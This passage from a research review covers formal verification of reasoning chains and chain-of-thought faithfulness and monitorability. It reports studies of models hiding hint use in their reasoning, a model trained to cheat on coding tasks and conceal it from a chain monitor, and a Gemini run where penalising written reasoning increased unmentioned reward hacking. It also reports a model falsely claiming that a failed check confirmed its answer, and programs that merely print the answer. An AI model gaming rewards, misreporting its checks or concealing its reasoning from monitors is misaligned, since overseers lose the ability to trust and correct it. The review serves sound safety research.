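| Reinforcement learning, sentences only | 35.7 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 4.8 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks | 51.0 | 70.0 | 78.6 | 20.8 | 51.9 |
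| SimpleTIR | 37.0 | 62.0 | 82.6 | 41.0 | 49.4 |

The checks seem to add about 15 points, but the comparison favours them in two ways. The models with checks can run code during the test, so the interpreter may account for some of the gain here too. The sentence-only models are also unusually weak. Both average about seven points less than the standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, which averages 43.7%.

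This model's headline gain of 10.4% is a relative improvement over the best model that reasons only in sentences. SimpleTIR averages only 2.5 points less than this model and scores far higher on AIME. Using code to calculate is therefore better for competition mathematics, while the logical checks help more with unfamiliar rules. A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 58.6%, compared with 51.3% for the best alternative of that size.

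Too many formal checks harmed the model's mathematics. In an early version of the data, every part ended in a verdict of "proved" or "disproved", and the model learned to use Z3 to check calculations instead of doing them itself. In one example, it had to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). It answered 81, and its muddled check returned "disproved", but it then wrote that on closer inspection the check had confirmed 81. Cao and colleagues fixed this by letting the model calculate freely and keep formal checks for logic, which substantially improved its mathematics.

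### Rewarding steps that a solver accepts

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) introduces PROOF-R1, a method that includes the solver's verdicts in the reward. It trains models on logic puzzles whose premises are given in both English and formal logic. The model first reasons freely, then writes a proof. For each step, it states which statements the step depends on, the rule applied and the conclusion.

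The solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the named statements alone, and a second program checks that the rule fits. Later steps can rely only on premises and on conclusions that have passed. A malformed step scores 0, one whose conclusion doesn't follow scores 0.1, one whose conclusion follows but that misuses its rule or makes no progress scores 0.3, and a fully valid step scores 1.

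The method also traces the final answer back through the named dependencies to find the steps that support it. The advantage of step t is

$$A_t = \lambda_v\,(R_t - b_\rho) + \lambda_o\, m_t\, \hat{A}$$

Here R_t is the step's score and b_ρ is the recent average score for steps that use the same rule. Â is the advantage of the whole response, based on its answer, as in GRPO. m_t is 1 if the final answer depends on the step and 0 otherwise. The two λs are weights.

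If Roger's problem were one of these puzzles, a response might contain the steps 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 2 = 7 and 5 + 6 = 11. All three are true, but the answer doesn't depend on the second, so that step would earn no credit for the right answer. Plain GRPO would give all three the same credit.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ProverQA, a set of generated logic puzzles, and compared the method with alternatives including SFT and GRPO with answer rewards. With the method, Qwen2.5 7B was 3.2 points more accurate than with the best alternative, and the share of its steps that passed every check was 10.8 points higher. Qwen3 8B already answered over 94% of the puzzles correctly, which left little room for more correct answers, but the share of its steps that passed every check rose to 94.4%, about five points above the best alternative.

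The next table shows results for the other two models, and for models trained on ProverQA but tested on two other datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Steps that pass every check, before | Steps that pass every check, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 54.0 | 9.2 | 23.0 |
| ProverQA, GLM-Z1 9B | 71.8 | 89.3 | 52.5 | 87.3 |
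| FOLIO | 88.9 | 90.9 | 38.9 | 59.7 |
| ProofWriter | 80.9 | 94.9 | 51.8 | 85.5 |

These are the largest gains in valid steps from any of the methods here, and they carry over to puzzles from other sources, including FOLIO, which requires kinds of rule that the training puzzles lack. Both parts of the reward contributed. On the hardest ProverQA puzzles, the Qwen2.5 model scored 44.9% with the full method, 37.9% without the step scores and 41.4% without tracing the answer's dependencies. Unlike a process reward model, the solver has no learned weaknesses for a model to exploit. But the puzzles are already formalised, so the method avoids the hardest part of checking ordinary text, which is formalising it.

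### What the data costs

Formal training data costs more than natural-language chains, mainly because dataset builders discard more of it and need extra model calls for every example. Guha and colleagues found that they could keep every natural-language trace without loss. Cao and colleagues kept 72% of their chains at the formalisation stage, so they had to translate about 1.4 chains for each one they kept.

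The yield also depends on which model translates the chains. On a sample of 103 chains, Claude converted 69% perfectly, Qwen3-235B 63% and DeepSeek-V3.2 49%.

At VeriCoT's pass rates, more chains would be discarded. Collecting 1,200 verified chains would take about 2,700 attempts on logic puzzles, 4,700 on biomedical questions and 7,900 on tax law. At DeepSeek's earlier figure of 1.2 cents per trace, writing even 7,900 chains would cost under $100. Checking them probably costs more, because each step needs at least one model call for translation and often more to extend the vocabulary, find premises and judge them.

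Generated puzzles such as ProverQA's avoid this expense because they come with their formulas. Training can still take longer. Cao and colleagues report that running checks roughly doubled reinforcement learning time compared with a similar model that used no tools, but they argue that the smaller dataset makes up for this.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver can prove only that one formula follows from others. If the translator turned "2 cans of 3" into 2 + 3, the solver would prove that Roger has 10 balls. VeriCoT acknowledges this limit, as do Cao and colleagues, who add that ambiguous descriptions are especially likely to produce faulty formulas. The ambiguity is then harder to see because it is in the translation rather than the chain.

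Translation errors also make some statistics hard to interpret. In an early test by Cao and colleagues, formal checks disproved 39% of the steps in chains that ended in the right answer. Some of those steps were surely wrong, but others may have been correct but mistranslated.

Researchers have answered this objection with several safeguards. VeriCoT states its premises in plain English for people to read, and a second model judges whether they are acceptable. The judge accepted 84 to 96% of them, depending on the dataset and the kind of premise. Cao and colleagues discard examples whose code doesn't give the predicted result, but this misses any misreading that affects both the code and the prediction.

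They also argue that a solver would reject a misreading as inconsistent. Their example is a question about what happens to the elasticity of demand (how strongly demand responds to price) when moving "northwest" along a demand curve, towards higher prices and lower quantities. The untrained model took this to mean lower prices. But moving towards lower prices is also consistent with a demand curve, so the solver would not reject this misreading.

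*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses two model calls to keep the translator from adjusting the problem to suit the chain. The first formalises the question without seeing the chain, and the second translates the chain using that version of the question. Compared with translating everything at once, this raised success on robot planning from 88.4% to 94.7%. It changed the score on AIME 2025 by only one problem in 30 and did slightly worse on questions about family relationships. Separating the calls removes one source of bias, but both can still misread the same sentence.

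### Reasoning with no ready formal language

Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic only if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system. Their counterexample is a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Someone could write rules for rivers, cups and waterfalls, but they would be inventing the formal system themselves.

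Supporters of formal methods reply that a chain doesn't have to be formal throughout. QuaSAR leaves some of the reasoning in words, and Chain of Code lets the model fill in what the interpreter can't run. VeryTrace runs every calculation and has a model judge the other steps one at a time, with their premises listed. Without extra training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Next 80B, a reasoning model, from 83% to 90% on AIME 2025 and from 60% to 89% on robot planning. On questions about family relationships, which require almost no calculation, it reached 70.0%, compared with 70.3% for a simpler method in which the model questions its own answer.

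The reply works for mixed problems, where the formal part can handle much of the reasoning. When a problem is purely verbal, a language model still gives the verdict, and the formal structure adds little. VeriCoT's low pass rate on tax law suggests that even a field with written rules is hard to formalise completely.

### Models that solve the problem while formalising it

In formalisation, the model is supposed to describe the problem and leave a solver to find the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, found that reasoning models often work on the answer as well. They asked three models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles, and told them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models still tried out or ruled out possible values in their reasoning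 traces. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

Most of that work was redundant, since the programs usually recomputed the answer from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of these just printed it. For Roger's problem, such a program would be `print(11)`. When the trace was wrong, programs that did their own search still found the right answer 32% of the time, but none of the 19 printed answers that could be checked was right.

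Amonkar and colleagues also tested remedies. Warnings in the prompt reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter, but replacing the values with placeholders, which the program fills in when it runs, cut the solver-like text by 97% with no loss of accuracy. For example, Roger would start with N1 balls and buy N2 cans of N3 balls each, so the model couldn't work out the total.

The study used prompting, but its results also matter for training. If a developer collects programs from a teacher model and keeps those with the right output, they would also keep `print(11)`, which only prints the answer, and SFT would teach the student to write it. Placeholders would prevent this where the values can be separated from the structure of the problem, but Amonkar and colleagues tried them only on the two scheduling datasets, with two of the models. In a tax case or a story about a family, the difficulty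 often lies in the wording, which placeholders can't replace.

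## Whether a trained chain still shows how the answer was reached

A solver can confirm that each step of a chain follows from the earlier ones, but not that the model used those steps to get its answer. A chain is correct if its steps are true and support the answer, readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reports what determined the answer.

A chain can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose Roger's problem includes a stray note, "answer key: 11". A model might take 11 from the note and still write "2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11", which is correct and readable but not faithful. If a model writes "2 cans of 3 make 5. 5 + 5 = 11" and really reaches 11 that way, its chain is faithful but wrong. R1-Zero's chains mixed English and Chinese, which made them hard to read, but they may have been as faithful as any others.

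### How training can separate the three

SFT trains a student to write steps like the teacher's, whether or not the student's own answer depends on them. Rationales that a teacher wrote after seeing the answer are especially poor examples, because they were written to justify that answer.

Answer-based rewards don't directly constrain the text of the chain, since every chain that ends in 11 earns the same reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the chain as something a model learns to write because it helps to produce a rewarded output. Training need not preserve details that matter only to a person reading the chain to check the model. Rewarding answers can still change the text indirectly. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model trained to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking chains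 as well.

Preference optimisation based on a chain's text rewards how the chain reads. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that human judges and reward models are given only the text, which isn't enough to determine whether an explanation matches how the model decided. If the judge dislikes responses that admit to using a forbidden source, a model can score well by using the source and leaving it out of the explanation.

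### The hint test

Nobody can look up what determined a model's answer, so researchers add a cue to the question and see whether the answer changes. Suppose Roger's problem is multiple choice and a model picks 11. The researchers then add "A Stanford professor believes the answer is 10", and the model picks 10. If its chain adds 5 + 2 + 3 and never mentions the professor, the chain is unfaithful. The faithfulness rate is

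$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer and the chain acknowledges it}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}$$

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the best-known results, from a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

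Young ran a similar test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and all the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. With the five kinds of written hint, models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

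Young also used a second method, which counted a chain as faithful if it contained certain key phrases and sent the remaining chains to a panel of three models. The two methods often gave different results. The last two columns give the percentage of chains that each method counted as faithful.

| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
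| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because a chain can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion determined the answer. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

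Some answers may also have changed by chance. The sixth kind of hint only moved the suggested answer to first place, and about 3% of answers changed to it. Only 11% of answers changed with the earlier-conversation hint. Chance could therefore explain part of that hint's low score, because a chain can't show the influence of a hint that had no effect.

Model size explained little of the variation in scores. Two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B, scored 81.0% and 56.3%. Young concludes that training matters more than size, but these models differ in too many ways to show which part of the training is responsible.

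### Faithfulness before and after training

Testing the same model before and after training is more informative. Ferreira and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model before and after DPO. In their algebra task, the prompt contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In their pronoun task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun in a sentence about a worker, such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about the job.

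For each training prompt, the model wrote ten responses, and the ones a reward model ranked highest and lowest became a preference pair. To measure faithfulness, Ferreira and colleagues also ran each test prompt without the cue (the solution or the job title). They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right (or stereotypical) answer only when the cue was present and did not mention using it. The figures are the percentages of unfaithful explanations, for the model's single most probable response and for the majority answer among 16 samples.

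| Training | Algebra, single | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| DPO, 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO, 27B reward model with a disclosure | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

DPO made explanations less faithful in six of the eight comparisons, though two of those changes were small. With the smaller reward model, explanations on the pronoun task became more faithful, so the effect depends on which responses the reward model scores highly. For the last row, the researchers added a sentence to a response whenever their test suggested that the model had relied on the cue. The reward model could then penalise using the cue as well as admitting to it, and the share of unfaithful explanations was lower in all four columns than in the row above.

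Training can also target faithfulness directly. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains per question from three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and scored how much the answer depended on each chain. In some tests, they cut the chain short, inserted a mistake or replaced the text with dots. If the chain was faithful, the answer should then change. In another test, they made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. They then trained each model with SFT on the most faithful chains, or with DPO on pairs of the most and least faithful chains.

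The gains in faithfulness were small, averaging 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for SFT on tests that mostly run from −1 to 1. Training a model to prefer a faithful chain to an unfaithful one therefore seems to help slightly more than training it to imitate a faithful one. Among the four tests that alter the chain's text, training on one improved results on another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on inserted mistakes often made models worse at a test in which the chain was reworded and the answer should stay the same, possibly because they had learned to react to any change in the chain, including changes that don't affect its meaning.

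Researchers disagree on how to read the rewording test. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) treats an unchanged answer after rewording as a sign of low faithfulness, while Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign of high faithfulness. The 2024 paper reports that fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-4 but made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model less faithful on two datasets. By Sun and colleagues' standard, the Llama result would be an improvement.

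Training for faithfulness may also lower accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on selected faithful explanations had mixed effects. On the TruthfulQA dataset, it made chains more faithful but lowered accuracy by about 20%. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy rose by 6 to 8% on science questions and barely changed on logic questions.

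According to Young's summary, Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers made chains modestly more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### What shorter chains leave out

Training for shorter chains can instead make them less complete or less legible. Anwar and colleagues measured this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, using another model to rate each chain from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. After 200 steps of training with a length penalty, the geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on a set of hard science questions. The ratings don't measure whether the model actually followed the chain.

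Anwar and colleagues then added a training stage that rewards a chain for making its own output easier to predict. For question x, the model writes n chains z with outputs o, and chain i earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

The reward is high when output i is much more probable after its own chain than after the other chains. In the example of Roger's problem, chains A and C end in 11, B in 10 and D in 12. If each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.98 and any other answer 0.01, chain A gets a reward of 0.68, because C also leads to 11, while chain B gets 1.36, because no other chain leads to 10. The reward therefore favours informative chains, whether or not they are correct. A second term penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given chain, to keep the model from changing what it does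 or inventing a private code.

This stage recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. In another test, the researchers started with a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. A monitor that read only the chains caught 1.4% of the cheating before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

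### A penalty on the written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google gives the details in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

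During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while openly discussed hacks fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

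The model could avoid the penalty if it stopped taking the shortcut or just stopped mentioning it, and not mentioning it was apparently easier. Training on preferences could have the same effect whenever the judge reads the chain and dislikes what it reveals, as in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. OpenAI had already found that strong supervision of the chain can teach models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

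DPO on correct and incorrect chains does not directly reward concealment, because a program chooses the preferred chain by comparing final answers and would accept "the note gives 11" as readily as a chain that conceals the note. The pairs are also usually fixed before training, which leaves less opportunity for new ways of hiding information to develop, although methods that collect new pairs in every round are closer to reinforcement learning. Some risk remains, because DPO changes the probability of all the text that differs between the two chains. If chains that mention a hint tend to end in wrong answers, DPO could make such mentions rarer. A hint test before and after DPO on pairs chosen by final answer would measure this, but neither Ferreira and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues used such pairs.

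Exposure to a grader does not always cause measurable harm either. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a similar accident at OpenAI, where some graders could see the chains of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that its measure of how much the chains reveal stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly accepts this analysis, but warns that the measure could miss a rare effect, such as a model no longer mentioning a harmful goal that it had only occasionally written about. Redwood puts the chance of this at about 3%.

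### Chains as incomplete evidence

*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical uses don't require a faithful chain. The reader only needs to be able to identify particular properties of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading chains can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

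The hint tests support this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Words about the hint appeared in about 88% of the chains but only 33% of the final answers, and in 11.8% of cases they appeared in neither. Such words alert a reader to the hint, but they don't prove that the model admitted relying on it. In Young's test, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers.

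If a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, the hint may still have determined the answer, and how likely this is depends on the model. Suppose hints determine half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that didn't determine its answer. If it mentions 88% of the hints that did, the absence of a mention lowers the probability that a hint determined the answer from 50% to 11%. At the 25% rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to 43%.

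Chains are more useful as evidence if models can't easily choose what to put in them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that leading models had little of this control. Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception with very strong control. Nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when the model came out.

More recent evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing one. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws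 on tests of unreleased models and similarly reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Current models can work out Roger's 11 without writing any steps, so a chain for that problem is weak evidence of how they got the answer. As models improve, the same will be true of harder problems.
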